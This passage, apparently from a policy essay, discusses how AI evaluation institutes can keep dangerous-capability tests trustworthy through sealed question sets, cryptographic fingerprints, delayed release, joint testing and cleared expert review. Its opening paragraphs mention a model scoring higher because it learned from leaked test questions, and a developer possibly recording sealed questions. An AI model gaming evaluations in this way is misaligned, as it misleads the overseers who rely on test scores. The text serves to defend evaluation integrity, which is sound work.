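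Sealed questions address the fear that a test has leaked. Suppose an institute writes 500 questions, divides them at random and uses only half. A new model scores 80% on the familiar half, and the institute then tries the sealed half. If the score drops to 70%, the model has probably learned from leaked questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/250 + 0.7 × 0.3/250) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

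so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be chance, though a five-point gap easily could be. The institute can't do this often. When it tests a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record the questions, so a sealed set may lose its value the first time the institute uses it.

An institute can also prove that it has not changed a test after seeing the results. Before running the test, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the full text. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the questions, but altering a single word would produce a different string. A reviewer who later sees the test can confirm that it is the original. This takes almost no effort, but it only rules out tampering and does not show that the test is good.

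Delayed release works better for some dangers than for others. Google's security researchers normally give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish the details. A state evaluator could treat weaknesses in a model's cyber safeguards in much the same way, because the information becomes less dangerous once the developer fixes those weaknesses. A recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous, so for biological tests, delayed release suits the scores and the reviewers' report much better than the test questions. The release date should be automatic, and an outside body should have to approve any extension. Otherwise, the institute could delay an embarrassing report forever.

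Joint testing and cleared review seem the most valuable of these measures, and they find different faults. A second institute can find that a score depends on a software setting, and a panel that includes a laboratory biologist can find that the questions test the wrong skill. Sealed sets and fingerprints are easy to add to both.

### Checking the hypothetical institute's written test

Before first using the written test, the hypothetical institute would enter it in a public register, publish the fingerprint and lock away half of the questions. It would also publish how the team wrote the questions, how specialists scored on them and what decision the test should inform. None of this would help someone make a weapon or a developer train a model to pass.

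A partner institute abroad would then run the open half on a model that anyone can download and compare the scores with the first institute's. Six reviewers with clearance, none employed by the first institute or involved in writing the test, would examine a sample of the questions. The first institute would publish their names, their instructions, as much of their report as it safely could, and its reply. It could use the test provisionally during the review, so that testing a new model would not be delayed.

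When the laboratory trial contradicts the test, the same panel could compare the two within weeks because it would already know the questions. It might find that most of the questions cover textbook facts and hardly any cover what to do when a cell culture dies. The institute could dispute this in its published reply, but it could no longer tell ministers that its critics had not seen the test.

The laboratory team should give the panel access to its evidence on the same terms. Its records would include the novices' conversations with the model, which may contain dangerous advice and private information, so the public could not see all of them either. The reviewers would want to know whether the novices failed because the model gave bad advice or because they asked it the wrong questions. Ministers would need to worry much more about the model in the second case, since a better-trained attacker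 might ask the right questions.
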